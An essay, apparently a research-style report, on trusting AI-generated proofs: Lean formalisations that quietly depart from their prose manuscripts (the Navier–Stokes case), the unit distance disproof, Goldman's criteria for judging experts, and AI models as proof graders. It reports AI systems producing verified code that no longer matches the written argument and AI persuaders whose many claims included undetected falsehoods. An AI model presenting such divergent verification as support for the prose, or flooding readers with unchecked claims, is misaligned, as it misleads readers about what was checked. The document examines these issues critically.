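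A system that formalizes a prose proof drafts Lean code with the prose as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, whether or not it still follows the prose. If the prose contains a false step, no faithful translation will pass, so the system can finish only by finding another argument.

The two arguments can also differ when both are right. In another example, the written proof shows that the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative if *A* is a symmetric matrix. It changes coordinates to make *A* diagonal, then adds the squares of the diagonal entries. The model's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of all the original entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the first method gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the second gives 1² + 2² + 2² + 1² = 10.

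A successful formalisation is still some evidence that the written proof is sound, but the evidence gets weaker as AI systems get better at repairing flawed proofs. Suppose half of all written proofs have a real flaw, and a system can formalise 90 per cent of the sound ones in Lean. If it can repair and formalise only 10 per cent of the flawed ones, a written proof whose formalisation succeeds has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If it can repair and formalise 80 per cent of them, the chance falls to 53 per cent, barely above the original 50 per cent.

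### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

One of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to determine whether, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can, and published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows a solution with an outside force, although many mathematicians care more about what happens without one.

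About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few mathematicians think the proof is wrong, mainly because the Lean code compiled.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the manuscript with the code. They noticed a mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. It found each of the two they describe in just over three minutes, but they had told it which passage they suspected, and they traced the differences through both versions by hand.

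The simpler mismatch is in an estimate for undoing an operation called N, which measures how fast a function F changes in a fixed direction. The function F lives on a square whose opposite edges join up, so it is a sum of waves. For a wave of frequency *k*, N may multiply its size by as little as about 1/*k*. Undoing N can then enlarge that wave by a factor of about *k*, and the proof has to show that the enlarged waves still have a finite sum. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order *m* reach. The two versions are:

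- manuscript: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are numbers that may depend on *m* but not on F. Controlling *m* derivatives of the answer requires *m* + 4 derivatives of F in the manuscript and *m* + 5 in the Lean code.

The manuscript's count looks right. If *m* + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has a size of at most about 1/*k*ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by *k*ᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by another *k*, which leaves 1/*k*³. The number of waves with a frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary lemma that leaves 1/*k*⁴, which is faster decay than the proof needs and requires the extra derivative. Lean's weaker estimate was evidently enough for the main theorem, since the whole proof compiled. But Lean has not checked the manuscript's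 stronger estimate, so a mathematician who quotes it is relying on the prose.

The other mismatch goes deeper. It comes from a lemma that shows two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The proof takes the difference *w* between their velocities, looks at it inside a ball of radius R, and needs to limit the effect of pressure near the edge. If A measures how steeply *w* varies inside the ball and B measures how large it is, the effect is at most:

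- manuscript: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms of the Lean and manuscript bounds agree once the manuscript's 1/R is multiplied through. The other terms differ, and the Lean bound depends on A as well as B. Bastounis and colleagues find it hard to say how the two bounds compare. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every moment, while the manuscript's may fail at a negligible set of moments.

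The arguments behind the two bounds also differ. The manuscript cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation, and this introduces A. One likely reason for the difference is that a written proof can cite a theorem, while a Lean proof needs a formal proof of everything it uses. An AI system may therefore save work by building a longer argument from easier facts.

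Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy and replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That reply fits the evidence, but it concedes the main point. If there are two proofs, the Lean check supports only one, and readers still have to check the other. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean version. A researcher who wants to use the manuscript's pressure estimate in another problem needs a referee to check it, or has to use the Lean bound instead. OpenAI could have shown the difference with a table of statements like the one in the Kaplansky paper.

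### How far a worst-case theorem reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem which, they say, shows that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They begin with an imaginary textbook. Its author picks a polynomial *p* and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation

*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

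The identity holds for every number *r*, but the definition may not produce a number. Suppose the equation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0. It has a solution for every *n*, such as *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one, and *r* does not exist. Lean might still accept a careless translation of the remark, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, so the remark reduces to 4 = 4.

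A faithful translator would have to notice that *r* does not exist, and this can be extremely hard. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. Imagine a device that could solve it anyway:

1. For a single value of *n*, a program can try every combination of *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and stop when it finds a solution. The device can say whether the program will stop, and so whether that *n* has a solution.
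2. The translator can ask the device about *n* = 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. If some *n* has no solution, the translator will eventually find it.
3. If every *n* has a solution, the questions never end, and the translator never learns that *r* does not exist.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works for all polynomials once there are at least nine unknowns besides *n*. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" are harder still, and there is no hardest level. In that sense the general problem is harder than any problem on their scale of difficulty.

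The theorem rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists, but not one that sometimes reports that it cannot tell. A translator could also ask the author to prove that *n* exists, as a good referee would. People face the same limit, since nobody has a general method for settling these questions by hand. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the hard cases come up. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though no method works for all programs.

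"Ambiguity" is also a slightly misleading word for what the theorem covers. The textbook's definition has only one meaning, but it is hard to find out whether anything fits it. That difficulty did not cause any of the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. GPT-6 Astra could have kept the manuscript's four derivatives, but nothing in the process required it to.

Experience with ordinary textbooks is a better guide to current practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported that the system had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through the translations and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the parts of an algebraic geometry book the system had proved were exactly the parts already in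 Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, mostly using other AI systems. These failures involved standard material that specialists could judge quickly, so they had nothing to do with undecidable problems.

### How readers make a theorem reliable

Before proof checkers were practical, mathematicians had to read a proof to find out whether it worked. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis based their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, on what happens when mathematicians read one. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues and, if they find it interesting and believable, writes it up in a paper. Some readers then restate the argument in their own terms. Others look for a simpler proof, extend the result, or use it to prove something in another field.

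Restating a proof, using its theorem or simplifying it can expose an error. Someone who restates a step has to understand it, which the author may not have done. Someone who combines the theorem with a known result may deduce something false, as Granville and Soundararajan did with a claimed theorem on gaps between primes. A simpler proof has fewer steps that could be wrong. At one error per thousand steps, cutting a proof from 1,000 steps to 100 raises its chance of being free of errors from 37 to 90 per cent.

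De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against plans to formally verify computer programs. They imagined a programmer returning to the computer after several hours to find the message "VERIFIED" and a proof far longer than the program. They thought nobody would read such a proof to a colleague, simplify it or use it elsewhere.

They were right that hardly anyone would read such proofs, but the Navier–Stokes case counts against their view that an unread proof cannot gain credibility. Mathematicians accepted the theorem within weeks without having worked through either version. That confidence still came from a social process, but the process was thousands of people using Lean and trying to break it, rather than people studying this proof. Their argument applies much better to the manuscript, because its lemmas will become reliable only if people restate, simplify and use them, and so far few people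 can.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He treated proofs as one means of doing so, and thought reliability was the wrong thing to concentrate on. He thought people were uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and the computer's case check did not show them why. In his view, their unease had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

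Thurston drew part of his evidence from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He expected this to attract people to the subject, but within a few years most people had left it. He thought this was partly because his papers gave readers the results without the way of thinking that had produced them. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and conversation, and other mathematicians could take the subject further.

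One mathematician's recollections cannot show how common this is. But 25 Fields Medalists expressed a similar worry on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement. In a statement that Bastounis and colleagues quote, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that ever-faster true-or-false verdicts could destroy a source of new ideas.

### Nine mathematicians rewrite a proof

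OpenAI's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows what readers can add to a machine-generated proof. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be 1 apart. He showed that a suitable grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, if the largest possible number is *n*^(1 + ε), ε should shrink towards zero as *n* grows. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had found arrangements for which ε stays above a fixed positive number.

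The rewritten proof released that day appears in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which has nine authors, though some accounts credit the proof to five mathematicians. The complete proof takes up about four pages, and most of the rest is individual reflections.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with complex numbers, which represent points in the plane. The prime 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5. This number is exactly 1 from zero, because 3² + 4² = 5². Adding it to any point in a grid with a spacing of 1/5 therefore gives another grid point exactly 1 away, except near the edge. More numbers of this kind give more unit distances. The AI proof's new step was to use a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which a single prime can split into *f* pairs of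 factors, with *f* growing without limit.

To get many such numbers, the proof multiplies together one choice from each pair and divides one product by another. This works only if both products belong to the same class. There are at most *r*²ᶠ classes, where *r* is a fixed number that limits the complexity of the number systems. So the proof needs far more products than classes:

- The AI proof used *t* different primes, each once. Each prime gives *f* pairs with two choices, which makes 2ᵗᶠ products. But splitting more primes puts more demands on the number systems, so the proof had to balance *t* carefully against *r*.
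- Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw after reading it that a single prime is enough if the proof uses it up to *k* times. Each pair then gives *k* + 1 choices, which makes (*k* + 1)ᶠ products. Because *k* can be as large as anyone likes while *r* stays the same, there is nothing to balance.

Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They replaced its number systems with a kind that is slightly easier to write down. They could not tell why the model had chosen the original kind, although one line of its recorded reasoning mentions possible "nuisances".

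Using a single prime, 101, made it possible to work out an explicit example, with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The example was chosen to be simple, not to give the largest possible ε. With this ε, the formula does not guarantee even two unit distances per point until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, whereas an ordinary square grid gets close to two per point with far fewer points. The result matters because it applies to all sufficiently large *n*, not because of any arrangement someone could draw.

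The rewriting left the theorem unchanged but showed readers which parts of the proof were new. Alon and colleagues identify two lemmas as the main novelty and trace the other ingredients to earlier work, including a 2007 idea of Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh and a theorem from the 1960s about infinite sequences of number systems. They note that much stronger versions of one step were already in the literature. A number theorist can therefore see what to learn from the proof and what to skip. The rewriting also means that nine named specialists have examined the argument, in a form that others can check in an afternoon or two. In a single day, the proof went through much of the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

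Readers of the Navier–Stokes manuscript have had no such help. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR, "The paper is not written for humans." He complained that it does not mark which parts are important and which are routine, or show how the ideas feed into one another. James Maynard said he had found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof, called it terribly written, but admitted that his own rushed, heavily AI-influenced paper was not well written either, apart from an introduction that contains the key ideas.

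Experts took more than a month to identify the method behind OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. Many had assumed that it followed a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which summarises a *Scientific American* report, describes how several groups of readers had concluded by mid-October that the resemblance was superficial. Gonzalo Cao-Labora suggested that OpenAI might have published the proof before understanding it. Spektrum's *Navier-Stokes-Beweis von OpenAI* also describes the approach as apparently independent. The Lean check could not have settled this, because a correct proof passes whether its method is old or new.

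The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody could digest 166 pages of estimates in a day, and the nine mathematicians had presumably seen the unit-distance proof before the announcement. People had already used OpenAI's Codex to improve the unit-distance proof's presentation. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could still help the field after "some serious re-writing".

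AI systems may be able to do some of that work. In November, the committee of physicists released OpenAI's Lean code for Yang–Mills theory while still withholding the written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* notes that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code. Bastounis and colleagues warn that such a text may be as unfaithful to the code as the code was to the original prose. But the text at least starts from an argument that Lean has checked, and a specialist who doubts a sentence can look up the lemma it describes.

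### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's four-page note is the only written version of his certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that readers can compare with the code. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. In a footnote, he admitted that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense", so readers cannot yet rely even on him to explain why the hypothesis is true.

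Masullo wrote a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, and can explain what each part is for and answer objections. Unlike the Lean proof, no program has checked the draft, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI. If it holds up, or if Masullo can repair the problem already reported, it may give people the explanation that the Lean proof lacks. Even a failed proof can contain useful lemmas.

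Alpöge's proof does not make Masullo's more likely to be sound in its details, just as the correct factorisation did not repair the faulty one. It also removes one way of catching a mistake, because nobody can deduce anything false from the Riemann hypothesis itself if it is true. Masullo's readers will have to test his intermediate results or check his steps.

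## Judging the source when the argument is out of reach

Most people will never test one of Masullo's intermediate results or run a proof checker on Alpöge's files. When two mathematicians disagree about an argument like these, such readers can only compare the mathematicians. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can do that rationally. A general right to accept what people say, of the kind Burge defends, does not help, because the novice cannot believe two experts who contradict each other. Goldman looks at five kinds of evidence that might favour one of them:

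- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- the judgement of people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Who seems to be winning

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true. An expert's argument consists largely of such statements, and the novice also struggles to judge how well they support the conclusion. So the argument rarely gives him a reason to believe the conclusion, but he may learn something from how the experts argue. Suppose one expert, Ruth, has an answer to every piece of evidence that her opponent, Tom, offers, while Tom leaves hers unanswered. Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that Ruth knows more, even though he cannot tell whether her answers are good.

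The inference is fragile, because a novice can't tell a bad answer from a good one. In the abc dispute, Mochizuki replied to Scholze and Stix's objection, so someone who checked only whether each point got an answer could not have found the gap. Goldman trusts the speed and smoothness of a reply even less, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can answer quickly and smoothly without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can make money by seeming convincing.

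### Equations and quick replies

Readers who cannot check an argument may also be impressed by things irrelevant to it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 people with postgraduate degrees and some experience of reading research. He asked them to judge the quality of the research in two published papers from their abstracts, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one abstract or the other, according to his account quoted in Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*. According to Washington Monthly, the sentence announced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave its equation.

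In one experiment, people judged the quality of two abstracts, one of which contained an irrelevant equation. People with degrees in the humanities and social sciences were more impressed by the abstract with the equation, but people with degrees in mathematics or science were not. The merits of the two papers do not explain the difference, because the equation appeared in one abstract for some readers and in the other for the rest. This suggests that an equation most impresses the people least able to see that it is irrelevant, though the experiment used only two short texts and measured opinions of quality, not belief in a conclusion.

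There is much more evidence about conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people, in a preprint first posted in June. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each group's change in opinion against that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Later experiments added coached debaters, a slowed-down AI system and professional canvassers:

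| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |
| AI systems held to human speed and message length | about 10 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. But they took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

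The total number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These experiments measured opinions about policy rather than judgements about proofs, and most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Each conversation also had only one advocate, so the experiments do not test whether an opponent would have exposed the false claims, as the designers of debate between AI systems hope. They still weaken Goldman's first kind of evidence. An AI system can answer every objection immediately and at length, so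 a reader who asks one to defend a doubtful manuscript should learn very little from the fact that it always has a reply.

### Ignoring convincing arguments

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading unorthodox books about ancient history and finding them convincing. The rebuttals then convinced him too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, so finding an argument convincing was hardly any evidence that it was right. He defends the drastic response of believing what most of the experts believe, even when he cannot answer the case against them.

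Even a reader with some judgement can be convinced by an argument against a well-established view that is probably unsound. Suppose only 1 per cent of such arguments are sound, and the reader finds 90 per cent of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones convincing. Out of 10,000 arguments, 90 sound ones and 4,950 unsound ones will convince him. By Bayes' theorem, an argument that convinces him then has less than a 2 per cent chance of being sound. The chance may be even lower if authors with a weak case work harder at being persuasive.

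The drawback of this policy is that the reader can learn of an expert mistake only after the experts admit it. In 1929 such a reader would have dismissed Kneser's objection to Dehn's lemma until other topologists accepted it. That might not have taken long, but specialists knew privately about the mistakes in Biss's papers for four years before Mnev posted his objections. If everyone followed the policy, nobody would find such mistakes. Alexander accepts this, and is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously. His policy also assumes that experts have formed a view, which they may not have done for a manuscript that appeared last week.

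### When a second expert adds nothing

Someone who defers to experts has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a second opinion can be worthless, even if the second expert is exactly as reliable as the first.

Suppose a proof is as likely to be sound as not. Expert X accepts 80 per cent of sound proofs and 20 per cent of unsound ones, and accepts this one. Expert Y then accepts it too. To get the new odds that the proof is sound, multiply the old odds by two ratios:

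P(X accepts, if sound) / P(X accepts, if unsound)

P(Y accepts, if sound and X accepted) / P(Y accepts, if unsound and X accepted)

The ratio for X is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the chance that the proof is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. If Y always repeats what X says, the ratio for Y is 1/1, so the chance stays at 80 per cent. It also stays there if Y repeats X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as whether he does so doesn't depend on whether the proof is sound.

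| What Y does after X accepts | Y accepts, if sound | Y accepts, if unsound | Chance that the proof is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Repeats X at random, 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Reads the proof, but leans towards X's verdict | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Judges independently, as well as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |

So Y need not be completely independent of X. He can hear X's reasons first and still add something, if he thinks of objections that X missed and would have changed his mind if they had succeeded.

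A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If ten experts reject a proof because they all repeat one colleague, they count as one expert, with a ratio of 4 against the proof. If two others accept it after judging it independently, their combined ratio is 16 in its favour, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the two are right. Goldman argues that creationism would not be more credible than evolution even if creationist scientists were in the majority, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

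The philosopher John Pollock objected that people are entitled to treat factors they know nothing about as irrelevant until they have evidence to the contrary. A novice who knows nothing about how two experts influence each other could then assume that they don't, and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman replies that people in the same field very often share teachers or other influences, and that novices can know this. He seems right that independence is a poor default assumption. But his reply only justifies giving the second expert less weight, and a novice can rarely tell how much less.

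Goldman's proof also assumes that the novice knows how reliable X is. If he does not, he can learn something about X's reliability from a follower who chose X carefully. Suppose X is equally likely to be the good judge described above or a useless one who accepts half of all proofs, sound or not. On average, X then accepts 65 per cent of sound proofs and 35 per cent of unsound ones, so X's approval makes the proof 65 per cent likely to be sound. If Y has studied X's past verdicts and would follow only a good judge, learning that Y follows X raises this to 80 per cent. Additional followers cannot raise it further, because even a good judge's approval makes the proof only 80 per cent likely to be sound.

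### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Established experts award degrees to students who have mastered the methods and facts that those experts consider fundamental, so readers cannot use degrees to detect a mistake that the whole field shares. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical about experts in general, citing evidence that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate.

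That evidence counts more against an expert's hunch than against an expert's check. Someone trained in algebra can find a wrong factorisation by multiplying it out, whatever their biases. But mathematicians also rely on hunches, for example when a referee skips a step because it looks familiar. A novice needs to know whether an expert's verdict rests on a check or a hunch, but cannot tell from the expert's credentials. Voevodsky thought colleagues hardly ever checked a trusted author's technical arguments in detail, so a strong credential can mean that fewer people have checked the argument.

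Novices can often find out who pays an expert more easily than they can check the expert's argument. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those funded by companies. The difference could arise without dishonesty, because companies may choose to fund research on the drugs they expect to do well. Whatever the cause, a company-funded study that avoids an unfavourable conclusion is weak evidence for the drug, because 95 per cent of company-funded studies do. An unfavourable conclusion in a company-funded study would be much stronger evidence against the drug.

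A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. If researchers exaggerate their evidence to compete for funding, their colleagues have the same reason to go along with it, so their agreement may reflect that shared interest rather than the evidence.

### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can later check some answers that they could not judge when the expert gave them, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. In 2001, few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can find out by looking up. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about such things, novices can infer that she has some knowledge or method that they lack, without learning what it is.

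Some questions also have so many possible answers that someone is unlikely to get them right by luck, as when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines or an engineer works out how to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Once novices have confirmed a few experts in this way, they can trust those experts' opinions of other people, including the experts' own students. Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally have the information they need. A juror, for example, cannot look up an expert witness's record.

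Mathematics should suit this method well, because outsiders can check certificates such as Cole's two factors or a formal proof. If a source produces both checkable and uncheckable results, outsiders can examine its record on the checkable ones. OpenAI's October release looks like an ideal case.

### What experts found in the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without a formal proof could be wrong.

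Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

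That makes 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is not an error rate, because some of the revisions may have been minor and nobody can have read most of the manuscripts closely in so short a time. Errors also spread from one manuscript to another, as the withdrawals show, so even a careful check of a few dozen could give a misleading estimate for the rest.

According to Infobae, Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at gave better credit to other mathematicians.

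### Goldman's evidence applied to a machine

A novice who opens one of the unformalised manuscripts usually has no rival experts to compare, because nobody has argued the other side. Experts may not understand the writing either. An unreadable paper can still be right, but fewer people will be able to tell if it is wrong. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not make sense of it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Hindustan Times describes a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October where many mathematicians criticised AI companies for almost impenetrable papers and for secrecy about new results.

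Most of the manuscripts also lack agreement from other experts. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the panel has not endorsed the findings. Douglas, who sits on the Yang–Mills committee, said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics, but his opinion of the whole collection does not mean that he or anyone else has checked a particular proof in it.

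The author is an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named, so it has no credentials in the usual sense, and readers have to rely on OpenAI's reputation instead. Bauerschmidt said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. OpenAI's name gets the manuscripts read, but it is weaker evidence of care than a mathematician's name on a single paper, because a false proof among hundreds released at once with a warning does less damage to the company's reputation than a false proof does to a mathematician's.

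OpenAI has an obvious interest in impressive results. It claimed that the problems behind its ten August results had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean does not check whether ideas are new or properly cited, so outsiders should be more cautious about OpenAI's claims of novelty and importance than about its formally checked theorems.

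Some of OpenAI's critics have interests too. Infobae reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies, and Alpöge works for a competitor. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Such interests are a reason to discount sweeping verdicts from either side, but not to doubt the sign error, which anyone with the right training can check.

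### Asking another AI system

A reader who cannot find a willing expert may ask an AI model to judge the proof. The Monash mathematician asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, about some of the results. The reply described at least one of the most prominent ones as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit.

The reliability of such a verdict depends on how often the model rejects sound proofs. Suppose 10 per cent of the unformalised manuscripts have a serious flaw, and the model rejects 80 per cent of the flawed ones but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. A manuscript it rejects then has only a 23 per cent chance of being flawed, and one it approves has a 3 per cent chance. If the model tends to miss the same errors as the one that wrote the proofs, and so catches only 40 per cent of the flawed manuscripts, its approval lowers the chance of a flaw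 only from 10 to 9 per cent.

Tests have found both problems. In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues had people grade language models' proofs for olympiad problems, and found that models acting as graders gave far higher marks. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so the size of that error is weak evidence about current graders. Also in 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and the more accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Grading written proofs may be different, because the grader can see the whole argument. But a reader still needs evidence that three AI models miss different errors before counting their approval as three independent opinions.

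### Ten problems with every attempt published

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 provides a small but unusually clean record of AI-written research proofs. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that eleven mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from their own research. The answers were not in print, so a model could not look them up.

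OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the attempts and acknowledges that it is hard to tell without expert review whether they are correct. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts, the company said that at least five were probably right. Experts had judged another wrong, although OpenAI had been confident in it, and were still reviewing several others.

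If OpenAI was also confident in the five proofs that held up, it was wrong about one of six. That is too few cases to establish the error rate, which standard statistical methods put anywhere from below 1 per cent to 64 per cent. The model was also older than the one OpenAI used in October, and people sometimes prompted it along the way. Still, the episode shows that a specialist can find a proof wrong after the company that produced it was satisfied with it. Because OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems, readers can also see how many it did not claim to have solved.

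### What the Lean proofs imply about the rest

Even if the 42 per cent of October's results with Lean proofs are correct, that does not show that the other 58 per cent probably are too. OpenAI's formalised results are in that group because they passed Lean, and a result whose formalisation failed would be among the rest. The formalised group would therefore look just as good however unreliable the model was. Correct predictions do earn Goldman's astronomer trust in her other claims, because she commits herself to a date before anyone can check it.

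The check actually leaves a higher share of flawed results in the other group. Suppose 10 per cent of all the results are flawed and none of the flawed ones gets a Lean proof. The flawed results are then all in the remaining 58 per cent, where they make up

10 / 58 = 17 per cent

The formalised results may also come from different parts of mathematics, since Mathlib covers some fields much better than others. A model's good record in number theory is weaker evidence of its reliability in a field where people and programs have checked little of its work.

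The Lean proofs show that the model can solve hard problems, which makes it more plausible that an unformalised manuscript from it contains a real proof than if the same text came from a source with no successes. But for a novice deciding whether to believe one manuscript, the model's best results matter less than how often it produces convincing but wrong proofs.

### Why unreported failures matter

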